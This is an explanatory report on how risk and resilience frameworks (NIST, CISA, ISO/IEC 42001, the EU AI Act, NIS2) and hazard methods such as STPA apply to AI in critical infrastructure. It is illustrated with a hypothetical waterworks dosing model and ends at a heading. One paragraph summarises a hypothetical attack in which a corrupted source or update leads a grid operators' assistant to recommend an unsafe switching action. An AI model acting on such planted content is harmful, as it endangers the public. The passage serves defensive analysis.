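# Risk assessment and resilience frameworks for critical infrastructure that uses AI: how they work and what evidence supports them

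## AI in power, water and transport systems, and what can go wrong

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would seriously harm public safety, health, security or the economy, such as power, water and transport. The United States divides its critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which checks federal programmes for Congress. Many operators, the organisations that run this infrastructure, now use machine-learning models or buy equipment that already contains them. Risk assessment and resilience frameworks are published guidance on how to judge what such a model could do wrong and how to limit the harm.

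The models that matter most here interact with operational technology (OT), the computers, sensors and controllers that run physical processes. Examples include pump controllers and building fire control systems. An error in OT can have physical effects, such as opening a valve, whereas the same error in an office IT system would produce something like a wrong invoice.

### Where the models sit

Engineers commonly describe a plant with the Purdue model, which sorts equipment into levels by its distance from the physical process. Three types of AI are used at these levels. A predictive model, fitted to past data, produces a forecast or a classification. A language model produces text in response to text. An AI agent is software that acts on its own, often with a language model choosing the steps. The table follows *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational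 Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies.

| Purdue level | What sits there | Example of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, valves, motors | Supplies the data for training predictive models |
| 1: local controllers | Small industrial computers, each regulating one process | Compact pre-trained models that detect anomalies or balance loads |
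| 2: local supervision | The screens and software through which staff watch and steer a process | Predictive models that warn staff of early equipment trouble |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Databases of past measurements, production management | Forecasts of when equipment will need maintenance |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office IT | Language models and agents for business processes; anomaly and threat detection across OT and IT data |

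CISA names no operators and mixes established uses with potential ones, so the table shows where AI can be used, not how widely it is used. Across the levels, vendors increasingly build models into devices, for example to predict how a grid's frequency will move, and some of these devices need an internet connection to work. An operator can therefore acquire AI without intending to. The boundaries between levels are also weaker in practice than in theory. Kovacs (2026), in *Only 13% of OT Network Segments Are Fully Isolated*, reports an analysis by the security firm Forescout in which OT devices often shared a network segment with other business equipment. The analysis covered OT in general, not specifically systems that use AI.

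It is hard to say how many operators have got this far. The most reliable figures are from the European Union. In 2025, 34% of electricity and utility companies used at least one AI technology, compared with 20% of all firms and generally less than 12% in transport and storage, according to data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*. The 2021 figure for electricity, gas and water firms was 9% in Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence in enterprises*, though the two groupings may not match exactly. These figures count any business use of AI, so the 34% would include a power company that uses it only to draft letters to customers.

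Industry surveys disagree about how widely utilities use AI. In the *2026 State of Industrial AI Report for Utilities* (2026) from Cisco, which sells network equipment to utilities, 62% of more than 175 decision-makers described their AI deployment in industrial operations as broad or mature. All worked at firms with revenues above $100 million. WaterWorld's *The State of Asset Management in Water & Wastewater* (2026), a survey of 100 water and wastewater professionals, found almost no AI in asset management. Company size and differences in what respondents count as deployment probably explain part of the gap. In Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026), a vendor-sponsored survey, 87.7% of respondents were using, testing or planning to use AI for OT security, but only 7.9% had deployed it for several functions. An older study, *Adoption of Artificial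 Intelligence in Drinking Water Operations*, had the advantage of a random sample. It found that 12 of 49 large US water utilities had used some AI, and that those uses were experimental, manual or partial. None of these figures shows how many plants use a model's output to control physical equipment.

### The dosing example

A hypothetical waterworks serves 200,000 people and adds chlorine to river water to kill microbes. Too little chlorine leaves the water unsafe, and far too much is harmful. The right dose changes with the river's condition. Ammonia reacts with chlorine and uses it up, turbidity (cloudiness) shelters microbes, cold slows disinfection, and the flow determines how much water there is to treat. A vendor's model uses measurements of flow, turbidity, temperature and ammonia to calculate a proposed dose every five minutes, or 288 times a day.

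Two safeguards help protect the public from the model's errors. Fixed logic, separate from the model, blocks any dose outside a set range. Downstream, an analyser measures the chlorine in the treated water and raises an alarm if the level is wrong. In the Purdue reference architecture, the sensors are at level 0, the fixed logic at level 1 and the model at level 2. The vendor updates the model each quarter, after the previous version has proposed about 26,000 doses.

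### How such systems fail

According to GAO, CISA divides AI risks to infrastructure into attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in the design and implementation of AI. Attacks that use AI threaten a waterworks even if it runs no AI. The other two categories concern the AI system itself, which can fail in many ways without being attacked.

The simplest problem is bad data. If a film grows over a probe in a river, the reading falls even though the water hasn't changed, and a model with no second source of information cannot distinguish a fouled probe from cleaner water. Training data can be bad too. CISA warns that consistent, high-quality sensor data is hard to collect across scattered operational technology (OT) sites, and that storing it centrally creates a new risk, because an intruder can use it to plan a more precise attack on the plant.

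A model can become less accurate even when its input data are correct. Distribution shift is a change in operating conditions that takes a model outside the data its vendor trained it on. Examples at a waterworks include a severe drought and a new treatment stage ahead of the dosing point. Drift is the loss of accuracy that builds up as conditions move further from the training data. Neither involves a broken component, so a maintenance crew could inspect the whole waterworks and find no fault.

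Connecting AI to existing systems also causes more mundane errors. Much OT equipment is old and has no standard data format, and some processes need an answer within a fixed time, so a correct output counts as an error if it arrives late. At the waterworks, a contractor might replace the flow meter with one that reports in different units. The dose would then be wrong even though the meter and the model both worked as designed.

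Attackers can tamper with the training data, the model or the live readings. Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the model reads. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field from the Australian research agency CSIRO, describes a hypothetical case on a power grid. A transmission company gives its control-room staff a vendor's assistant that draws on engineering manuals, incident tickets and notes on the grid's layout. An attacker corrupts one of those sources or a model update. During an emergency, the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action that looks consistent with procedure. An operator who is short of time and tired of alarms accepts it. Other tools then reuse the same false information, which delays containment.

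The attack in that story succeeds only because a person goes along with it. Over-reliance on AI also does harm without an attacker. Staff who trust a model may miss a danger that the model has missed, and CISA adds that they can lose the skill of running the equipment by hand, which they will need when the model is out of service. False alarms also distract staff and add to their workload.

The remaining problem is scale. A model depends on a supply chain of data, software, cloud services and update channels, and Thapa and colleagues point out that a compromise in that chain can put otherwise independent organisations at risk together. If the vendor sells its dosing model to forty waterworks, one faulty update can reach all forty in the same week. The neighbouring works that would normally help would then have the same fault. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause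 defeats several supposedly independent parts at once, and they have methods for quantifying it.

### Why a learned model differs from ordinary control software

Ordinary control software has bugs too, but machine learning differs from it first in how the correct behaviour is specified. For the fixed logic at the waterworks, an engineer wrote a rule that accepts doses between two values and rejects all others, and a tester can check the program completely against that rule. Much of the appeal of machine learning is that nobody has to write down the right dose for every combination of flow, turbidity, temperature and ammonia. The vendor therefore has no such rule to test the model against, only examples and a score for how well the model fits them.

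Training examples cover only a small fraction of the possible input combinations. If each of the four inputs can take 100 distinguishable values, there are 100 million combinations, while a year of five-minute records contains about 105,000 examples. Most of the 100 million never occur in a real river, and a decent model performs well in conditions that lie between the ones in its data. Errors are more of a concern at the edge of the data or beyond it, where a good average score is weak evidence of accuracy.

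A model's errors also differ from mechanical wear. A manufacturer can measure how often pump bearings fail by running enough of them, and when one pump wears out, a spare will usually still work. The dosing model proposes the same dose whenever it gets the same readings, so an error can go unnoticed for years and then recur every five minutes for as long as the conditions that trigger it last. A second copy of the model cannot serve as a spare because it would make the same mistake. Ordinary software has the same problem, but an engineer can usually trace the fault to a particular instruction and correct it. Developers usually build some randomness into language models, however, so the same question can get different answers.

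When an engineer changes one line of fixed logic, a colleague can work out what the change affects, but retraining an AI model can shift the whole model slightly. At a water treatment plant, for example, the new version may perform better on average but worse in cold, cloudy water, and the operator may not find out until winter. Test results and operating experience from the previous version therefore only partly apply to the new one.

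### Listed and unlisted failures

Suppose engineers at a waterworks have listed the failure modes of an AI model that recommends chlorine doses, meaning the ways the model and the equipment around it can go wrong. One is a drifting ammonia sensor. Its reading falls a little each week, so the model recommends slightly less chlorine than the water needs. The engineers know roughly how fast such sensors drift, and they check this one against a laboratory sample every month.

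Now a factory upstream begins to discharge warm water rich in ammonia. In the same two weeks, a film grows over the ammonia sensor and keeps its reading low. The training data contain no such combination of readings and river conditions, so nobody can predict what dose the model will propose. If the dose is too low but still inside the band, the fixed logic will accept it. The only remaining safeguard is then the chlorine analyser, and the change in water chemistry may affect its readings too.

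Each half of this event is easy to imagine on its own, and a more thorough assessment might have combined them. An unknown failure mode is one that the assessment did not list, and this one might have been obvious to someone at the factory or at another waterworks on the same river.

Risk assessment means listing what can go wrong and rating each item, usually by its level of risk, which combines how likely an event is with how much harm it would do. Resilience is the ability to keep an essential service going, or restore it quickly, when something fails or is attacked, whether or not that event was on the list. At the waterworks, resilience depends heavily on the fallback, the simpler automatic or manual operation that takes over when staff no longer trust the model, and on how long they can keep it going.

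Operators can overestimate how well their plants would cope with a system failure. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) describes a survey by the security training organisation SANS. Every industrial security chief who answered expected their plants to keep running through a complete compromise of office IT. Of the 696 practitioners in the main survey, only 15% said their critical processes could sustain safe manual production, without central control systems, for more than 48 hours, and 40% did not know. The sample of chiefs was small, and the questions were about ordinary operational technology (OT), not AI. The results are still relevant to AI because a plant that cannot run by hand for two days has little to fall back on when its AI model fails.

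A framework sets out duties, steps or outcomes for managing risk, such as a requirement to evaluate the level of each risk. A method is a defined procedure for finding or rating risks. Fault tree analysis, for example, works backwards from an unwanted event, such as under-chlorinated water leaving a treatment plant, to the combinations of faults that could cause it. A framework may leave the choice of method open, so an operator can satisfy it on paper while using a poor method.

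There are five competing approaches to judging and limiting the risk in a plant like this one. Security agencies and standards bodies extend operators' existing governance frameworks to cover the model. System-safety engineers look for hazards across the whole waterworks, including its staff and its vendor. A hazard is a state that can lead to harm even when no component has broken. Reliability engineers calculate the probability of each failure and of the combinations that end in harm. Security testers attack the system, or a copy of it, to find out what fails. Others assume that the model will eventually fail in a way nobody predicted, and design the plant so that the failure does little damage.

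## The case for extending existing security and AI governance frameworks

A large waterworks that buys a dosing model will normally already have an equipment inventory, rules about who can change settings, an incident plan and auditors who check all this. Supporters of extending existing frameworks want the operator to add the model to that programme, much as it would a new pump controller, rather than build a separate regime for AI. The main supporters are the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes guidance but does not regulate; CISA and its partner agencies; and the bodies that write international standards.

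The practical argument is that a second regime would compete for the time of the few employees at a water utility who understand both the plant and its computers. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) describes what happens when a company treats each AI framework as a separate project. Security staff take one, engineers another and lawyers a third, and the company ends up with several AI inventories and several lists of risks. Dhiman relies on documents and practitioners' accounts, which are evidence that this happens but not of how often.

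Many AI failures also have causes that plant staff already guard against. To corrupt the dosing model's training data, an attacker has to get into the server that holds it. If a contractor installs a flow meter that reports in the wrong units, the procedure for approving equipment changes should catch the error. CISA therefore advises operators to keep using access control, encryption and auditing for AI systems, and to add measures against newer attacks such as prompt injection.

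Managers also have to compare AI risks with other risks. In October 2026 NIST released a draft guide, announced in *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), that puts AI, cybersecurity, supply chain and OT risks in one portfolio so that executives can weigh them all in the same financial and operational terms. The manager of the waterworks may have money for a second chlorine analyser or an outside review of the model, but not both. That choice is hard to make well if different teams have assessed the risks each would address on different scales.

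### The four NIST functions at the waterworks

The broadest of these texts is NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, which NIST released in January 2023 for voluntary use with any AI system in any sector. NIST sorts the work into four functions:

- **Govern** covers policies, responsibilities and the authority to make decisions.
- **Map** covers what the system is for, whom it could affect and what could go wrong.
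- **Measure** covers testing and monitoring.
- **Manage** covers the decisions that follow, such as whether to use the system at all, which risks to treat first and how to recover from a failure.

Govern runs through the other three, and organisations repeat the work as the system and its surroundings change.

At the waterworks, Govern starts with naming someone on each shift who has the authority to switch the model off without first calling the vendor, and someone who must approve each quarterly update before it reaches the plant. The manager also decides in advance how much risk is acceptable, for example that the works will never rely on the model alone to keep chlorine above the safe minimum.

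For Map, the engineers write down the model's purpose and its surroundings, from the factory upstream to the analyser downstream, and then list what could fail. NIST also asks them to document the likelihood and size of each impact. Several years of monthly laboratory checks would support a reasonable estimate for the drifting ammonia sensor. The engineers have no similar record from which to predict how the model will behave after its next update, and NIST leaves them to decide how to fill that gap.

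An operator could easily go wrong with Measure. Suppose that about 520 of the roughly 26,000 doses in a quarter, or 2%, are for cold, cloudy water. If the model gets half of those badly wrong and every other dose right, it is still 99% accurate overall. The engineers therefore need separate results for cold, cloudy water, and new ones after every update. They can run last winter's readings through the new version, compare its proposals with the doses that laboratory samples showed to be right, and count how often the fixed logic would have stepped in.

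Under Manage, the works uses those results to make decisions. If the new version does worse in winter conditions, the manager can refuse the update, accept it for the summer only, or narrow the range of doses that the fixed logic allows. The works also needs a rule for when to switch to the fallback, such as after two consecutive analyser readings outside the limits, and staff who have practised the switch.

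A good part of the case for extending existing frameworks is that this is familiar work. A competent waterworks does something similar when it replaces a pump.

On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of version 2.0 of the framework for public comment. The draft keeps the four functions but changes the name to the SI Risk Management Framework. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term NIST has been adopting in its communications since an executive order of 29 September 2026. The new term covers the same technology as the old one, including ordinary predictive models, so the new name does not take the dosing model out of scope.

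### Adding AI to a security programme

For guidance on attacks, NIST refers users of its AI framework to its older Cybersecurity Framework, now in version 2.0. It has six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. Under each function, NIST lists outcomes, such as an up-to-date hardware inventory. An organisation compares its own practice with these outcomes and plans how to close the gaps. A "profile" adapts the outcomes to a particular setting, and NIST has already produced profiles for manufacturing, finance and telecommunications.

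Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) do the same for AI in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*. They assume an organisation already has a cybersecurity programme, then go through the framework's outcomes and add what changes when AI is involved. They cover protecting AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. Load balancing on a power grid is one of their examples of a system that needs protection.

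For the dosing model, most of the additions would fit under existing headings. The inventory would list the model, its training data and the channel that delivers its updates. Staff who already watch the network for intruders would also log the model's inputs and outputs. The recovery plan would include a clean copy of the last working version.

The profile by Megas and colleagues covers only cybersecurity, which is a serious gap for a waterworks. It covers an intruder who lowers the ammonia reading but not a film that grows over the probe and lowers the reading by the same amount, although customers would drink the same under-chlorinated water in both cases. An operator that extends only its security programme will therefore miss failures not caused by an attacker, so it also needs the broader AI framework or its own safety engineering.

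The profile is also unfinished. Comments on the preliminary draft closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST planned to release a fuller draft that year. According to the project's page, *Cyber SI Profile*, NIST held three more working sessions in April and May and was still reviewing comments in mid-November. NIST is also writing more detailed "overlays" that adapt its catalogue of security safeguards to particular uses, including predictive models and AI agents.

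### Guidance written for physical plant

Unlike the two NIST frameworks, the joint guidance that CISA and its partners published in December 2025 is specifically about operational technology (OT), which controls physical equipment such as valves and pumps. Its four principles are that operators should understand AI and its risks, consider whether it suits the OT task, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes. The guidance also extends existing practice, because the agencies tell operators to assess AI within their current processes for evaluating risk. Beyond cybersecurity, they say operators should revise their functional-safety procedures, which protect people and property from physical harm, to cover the new ways in which a plant with AI can fail.

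CISA's firmest advice is that language models, which can produce plausible falsehoods, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (OT). A language model at the waterworks might summarise maintenance records, but it should not decide whether the water is safe to send out.

CISA also wants operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, because a problem can escalate before anyone notices. With the dosing model, control-room staff could approve all 288 proposals a day, but after a week of nearly identical numbers they would probably do so without checking carefully. CISA's other suggestions fit this model better: safety thresholds, readings from a second sensor, and human approval at chosen points, such as when the proposed dose changes sharply. The agencies also want a failsafe that returns the process to conventional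 automation or manual operation. That is sound advice, but the SANS survey suggests that many operators would struggle to run by hand for long.

Under the guidance, operators first consider whether they need AI at all or whether an established technology would do. CISA illustrates this with a fictional plan to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The plan's targets include 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, and the only risk it lists is that staff might replace equipment too early. It omits what looks like a worse risk, that the model misses a failure and the generator breaks down without warning. The plan does require reliable detection, and a half-page example can't be expected to cover everything, but a busy utility could overlook the same risk that nine agencies left out.

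NIST intends to adapt its AI framework for critical infrastructure. In April 2026, *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) set out plans for a profile that would address old equipment, the need for deterministic behaviour (the same input always gives the same output) and systems that fail safely or lose performance gradually. One of its examples is a plant-monitoring system with a check for distribution shift, meaning conditions outside the range in which engineers have verified the system. Operators would also use the profile to tell developers and suppliers what they require. The note is two pages long and contains no procedures, and no draft of the profile seems to have followed by early December.

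### What the vendor knows and what the operator knows

An operator that buys a model cannot see inside it, so it needs information from the vendor to assess the dosing system properly. The vendor knows what data it used for training, how it tested the model and what changed in the latest update. The vendor also needs information from the operator, who knows the river, the condition of the sensors and how the night shift actually responds to alarms.

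In 2024, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department, published a voluntary framework that tried to divide responsibility for AI in critical infrastructure. According to GovTech's *DHS Issues Guidance on Adopting AI in Critical Infrastructure*, cloud providers should secure the computing facilities and watch for anomalies. Developers should design for security, evaluate how their models could fail and support independent assessments. Operators should protect the systems they deploy, monitor their performance and report back to developers. Public bodies and civil society should help with standards and research. This division is sensible, but because the framework is voluntary, developers can refuse independent assessments without breaking any rule. Alejandro Mayorkas, then the head of DHS, hoped that wide adoption would help prevent premature regulation.

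CISA's answer is the purchase contract. Operators should demand the following from vendors of OT equipment that contains AI:

- explicit details of what the AI features do
- a software bill of materials, which is a list of the product's components, and information about where the model is hosted
- notice if the vendor finds signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action
- limits on the use of the operator's data, including for training
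- an answer on whether the product can run on site without a constant internet connection
- the ability to switch AI features off under agreed conditions

The notice could matter most for the waterworks. If the vendor has sold the same model to forty works and one of them finds a fault, the other thirty-nine will be warned only if the vendor tells them.

An operator can learn a fair amount about a model even if the vendor is secretive. It can record the model's inputs and outputs, test each new version on its own historical data, and run the model for several months alongside the existing method without letting it control anything. These steps show engineers how the model behaves in conditions the river has already produced, but not what ammonia levels the training data included or whether the vendor tested the latest version on cold water. A vendor could supply both facts without revealing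 the model itself, so they are reasonable to ask for, though a single mid-sized waterworks may lack the bargaining power to get them.

The division of duties among model developers, deployers and users is still unsettled. In November 2026, NIST published a report on a workshop about AI incidents with more than 400 participants. The report, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists clarifying these responsibilities among the remaining work.

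### Certification and law

An operator that wants outside confirmation of its practices can seek certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies, roles and routines by which an organisation controls its use of AI. The organisation plans, acts, checks the results and fixes problems. It must assess its AI risks and, where a system could seriously affect people, the effects on them. An annex lists 38 safeguards under nine objectives. Certificates typically last three years, with an audit every year. The standard has the same structure as ISO/IEC 27001, the widely used information security standard, so a company already certified to ISO/IEC 27001 can build on the same documents and audit routines. A companion text, ISO/IEC 23894, adapts the general risk-management standard ISO 31000 to AI, but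 it is guidance and organisations cannot be certified to it.

Dhiman stresses that the auditor certifies the organisation's processes, not any particular system. A vendor could hold a valid certificate and still sell a model that doses badly when the water is cold. Dhiman also warns against the popular tables that match the clauses of one framework to those of another, because they imply that a voluntary certificate can replace legal compliance.

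The European Union's AI Act makes some of this compulsory. Its high-risk category includes AI systems intended as safety components in road traffic, in critical digital infrastructure and in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. As adopted in 2024, the Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. The dosing model probably qualifies, since too little chlorine endangers health. Its vendor might argue that the fixed logic and the analyser ensure safety and that the model only saves chlorine. If the vendor is right, the model falls outside the high-risk category and is exempt from nearly all of the duties that follow.

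Those duties fall mainly on the vendor, which must run a risk-management process, control the quality of its data, write technical documentation and design the system for logging and human oversight. It must also show that the system is accurate, robust and secure. For AI in this infrastructure category, the vendor carries out the conformity assessment without an outside body. The operator must follow the vendor's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs and assign competent people to oversee it. An operator that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the vendor's duties.

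None of the Act's high-risk duties applies yet. They were due in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, including infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI safety components in products already covered by EU product-safety law. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

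The EU's NIS2 directive, which member states implement through national law, is much closer to extending an existing framework. It covers most medium-sized and large operators in sectors such as energy, transport and drinking water. They must manage the risks to their network and information systems, including risks from suppliers, and send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. Senior management must approve the risk management measures. NIS2 has no separate duties for AI, so an operator would treat the dosing model as one more part of its systems. The EU has therefore both extended its security regime and created a separate one for AI.

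In the United States, binding duties come mostly from sector-specific laws. Under America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018, water systems that serve more than 3,300 people must assess their risks and resilience, including those of their electronic systems, and review the assessment every five years. The vendor of the dosing model would issue 20 updates between reviews. Voluntary frameworks can also gain legal weight. Colorado's original AI law recognised the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for a legal defence, according to Dhiman, though the state repealed and replaced that law in 2026.

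| Text | Scope | Who acts | Must they rate likelihood? | Evidence | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Any AI system | Organisations that build or use AI | Yes, by any method | Own records of risks, tests and decisions | No |
| NIST Cybersecurity Framework with draft AI profile | Security of AI, and attacks that use it | Organisations with a security programme | Yes, by any method | Comparison of current practice with target outcomes | No |
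| Joint guidance of 2025 | AI in OT | Operators, with demands on vendors | No set rating | Tests, logs, audits, vendor's documents | No |
| DHS framework of 2024 | AI in critical infrastructure | Cloud providers, developers, operators, public bodies | No set rating | None prescribed | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management of AI | Vendors or operators that want a certificate | Yes, where applicable | Documents and outside audits | No, unless a contract requires it |
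| ISO/IEC 23894 | Risk management for AI | Any organisation | Yes, by any method | None for certification | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | AI safety components in listed infrastructure | Mainly vendors; operators oversee use | Yes, for vendors | Technical documents, logs, conformity assessment | Yes, from December 2027 |
| NIS2 | Cybersecurity of essential services | Operators and their management | They must take it into account | Records of measures, incident reports | Yes, through national law |

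### The objection that the method is missing

Almost every text in the table specifies a result but not how to reach it. An operator can "identify risks" through a month of analysis or an afternoon with a spreadsheet. A hasty engineer at the waterworks could go through all four NIST functions relying on the 99% average and never look at the cold-water doses. An auditor who checked the completed file against the framework might find nothing missing.

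Jason Stanley, in *Thoughts on NIST's Draft Cybersecurity Framework Profile for AI*, calls the draft a useful step but wants it to be more operational, with named deployment patterns, defined kinds of evidence and documents for use in procurement. CISA notes that international technical standards for AI mostly fit office IT, that auditors may struggle to trace a model's decisions, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that operational technology (OT) requires. CISA also leaves open whether tools for explaining those decisions are good enough for OT. An operator told to extend its existing standards to the dosing model may therefore find no suitable standard for the points that matter most.

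Defenders of the frameworks can reply that a single compulsory method would suit few operators. A grid's protection equipment must act within a fraction of a second, while a waterworks has minutes or longer to correct a chemical dose. A method designed in 2023 for predictive models would also be a poor fit for today's AI agents. On this view, a general framework supplies a common vocabulary and a list of outcomes, and each sector chooses methods that suit its equipment.

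In banking, OCC (2026) extends the rules that banks already follow for their models into a framework for examiners to judge how banks use AI. The document, from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank supervisor, covers vendors, testing and internal audit, and includes an illustrative method for sorting AI systems into risk tiers. In transport, Dhiman cites a scheme that condenses the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act into twelve safeguards for intelligent transport systems.

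This reply holds where someone at the sector level chooses the method for assessing risk. Bank examiners, for example, can ask to see a bank's test results. An American water utility has a NIST profile that is still only a concept note, joint guidance that sets no method for rating risks, and a statutory review every five years. For now, the utility's own engineers must choose the method, so how well an extended framework protects the public will depend on their choice.

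## The case for analysing the whole system for hazards

System-safety engineers would start with the harm the waterworks wants to prevent, then work back through everything that influences the dose, including the vendor, the control-room staff and the information each receives. They argue that accidents in systems run by software often happen while every part works as designed. Engineers who look only for broken parts will miss those accidents.

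The best-known advocate is Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) uses the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as an example. The lander's software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as the legs touched the ground. Sensors on the legs also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. This behaviour was expected, but nobody had put it in the software requirements, so the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

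Some nuclear engineers share Leveson's view. *Using Systems Theoretic Perspectives for Risk-Informed Cyber Hazard Analysis* (Williams and Clark, 2019) describes a hypothetical digital controller that shuts a reactor down whenever the pressure passes a limit. Staff expect and accept pressure above that limit during start-up, so the controller would stop them from starting the reactor. Williams and Clark work at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for power companies, sponsored their research. Car and aircraft engineers have also been writing standards for Leveson's method.

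### The older methods

Leveson pointed out in slides for INCOSE, a society of systems engineers, that the common hazard analysis tools were 40 to 65 years old and were based on the assumption that broken components cause accidents. These tools work well for pumps and valves, and engineers still use them widely.

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts. As Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) describe it in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, a team lists what each part has to do, how it could fail, what the effect would be, what would cause the failure and how anyone would detect it. The team scores severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10 and multiplies the three scores, then deals with the highest products first. A high detection score usually means that the failure is hard to notice. With invented scores, part of an FMEA for the waterworks might look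 like this:

| Part | Failure mode | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ammonia probe | Reads low | Model proposes too little chlorine | 8 | 5 | 4 | 160 |
| Chlorine analyser | Reads high | Staff get no alarm when chlorine is low | 7 | 3 | 6 | 126 |
| Dosing pump | Stops | No chlorine enters the water | 9 | 3 | 2 | 54 |

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which comes from the chemical industry, starts from deviations. *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems* (Teikari, 2014) explains that the team divides the plant into sections and pairs guidewords such as "no", "more" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow and temperature. For example, pairing "less" with "flow" at the chlorine line gives the deviation "less chlorine flow". The team then looks for its causes and consequences and decides whether the existing safeguards are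 good enough. A study usually takes several weeks.

Fault tree analysis works backwards from one unwanted event. Engineers join causes with an AND gate if all of them must happen and an OR gate if any one is enough. In Teikari's example, two pumps supply a tank, and either is enough on its own, so the tank runs short only if both fail. Each pump has four possible causes of failure, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of causes that produce the event. Minimal cut sets are useful even without probabilities, because a set with only one event means that a single fault can cause the accident.

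All three methods are harder to apply to software. Engineers know how a valve fails from experience and from the manufacturer, but Teikari notes that the failure modes of software are generally unknown, so teams have to rely on expert judgement. A team at the waterworks could add "model proposes the wrong dose" to its FMEA, but the method would do little to help them work out when or why that would happen.

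Leveson and Thomas also object to studying the parts separately. That works only if each part behaves the same way in isolation as it does in the plant, with no feedback between parts. People behave differently in the plant, where staff who approve near-identical doses all day are likely to stop checking them.

### STPA at the waterworks

Leveson's alternative, systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), treats safety as a matter of control. A controller, which can be a person, a computer or an organisation, gives commands and receives feedback. An accident happens when the commands fail to keep the process within safe limits.

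The team begins with the losses it wants to prevent, such as customers falling ill. It then defines the hazards that could lead to them. For the waterworks, two would do:

- **H1:** Water leaves the works with too little chlorine.
- **H2:** Water leaves the works with too much chlorine.

Leveson and Thomas want hazards to describe the whole system, so that the team doesn't settle on a cause too early. "The ammonia probe fails" would not count as a hazard, because it is only one possible cause of H1. They recommend listing no more than about seven to ten hazards.

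Next the team draws the control structure, with commands pointing down and feedback pointing up. The manager sets rules for the control-room staff, who can switch the model off. The vendor updates the model. The model sends dose settings through the fixed logic to the pump. Sensors send river readings to the model, and the analyser sends readings of the treated water to the staff.

The drawing already shows that the model does not receive the analyser's reading, so it has no information about whether its last dose worked. An engineer who checked the equipment list item by item could easily miss this weakness, because no part is broken.

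The team then considers four ways each command could be unsafe: nobody gives it, somebody gives it in the wrong circumstances, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it lasts too long or stops too soon.

| Command | Not given | Given when unsafe | Wrong time | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model sets a dose | No new dose while ammonia is rising (H1) | Dose too low for cold, cloudy water (H1) | Dose rises after the ammonia has already passed the dosing point (H1, H2) | High dose continues after the ammonia has gone (H2) |
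| Staff switch to the fallback | Staff leave the model in charge while its doses are wrong (H1, H2) | Staff switch when nobody on shift can dose by hand (H1, H2) | Staff switch after unsafe water has left the works (H1, H2) | Does not apply to a single switch |
| Vendor installs an update | Vendor holds back the fix for a known fault (H1, H2) | Vendor installs a version that is worse in cold water (H1) | Vendor installs it before the works has tested it (H1, H2) | Does not apply to a single installation |

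Leveson and Thomas say that these four categories are provably complete, but the team still has to think of the circumstances. Nobody will write "cold, cloudy water" in the table without some reason to suspect that the model performs poorly in those conditions.

For each unsafe command, the team works out what could cause it. The controller may break down, follow a bad rule, receive wrong information or act on an unsafe command from elsewhere. The model might set too low a dose in cold water because its training data contained few winter records, or because the flow meter reports in the wrong units. The team also looks for cases where a correct command has no effect.

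In one such case, no part is broken. The factory upstream starts to discharge ammonia, the probe measures it accurately and the model correctly proposes a much higher dose. But the fixed logic blocks that dose because it exceeds the upper limit engineers set before the factory opened. The pump carries on at the old rate, so under-chlorinated water leaves the works. The analyser should raise an alarm, but by then some of the water may be on its way to customers.

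An FMEA of the fixed logic would probably list "fails to block an excessive dose" and "blocks a dose within the range". It would be less likely to list "blocks a dose outside the range when the water needs it", because the engineers built the logic to block such doses. A good HAZOP team might find this hazard under "less chlorine flow", so STPA is not the only method that could identify it. Leveson and Thomas, who are not neutral, claim that in every comparison STPA found everything the older methods found and more.

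Finally, the team turns the unsafe commands and their causes into requirements:

- The fixed logic must alert staff whenever it blocks a dose.
- Engineers must review its limits when the river or its users change.
- A separate program must compare the model's doses with the analyser's readings and warn staff if the two don't match.
- The vendor must not install an update until the works has tested it on last winter's readings.

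Each requirement traces back to an unsafe command, a hazard and a loss, so a manager who wants to drop a requirement can see its purpose. The requirements would also give the works specific entries for NIST's Map and Measure functions.

### Looking inside the learned component

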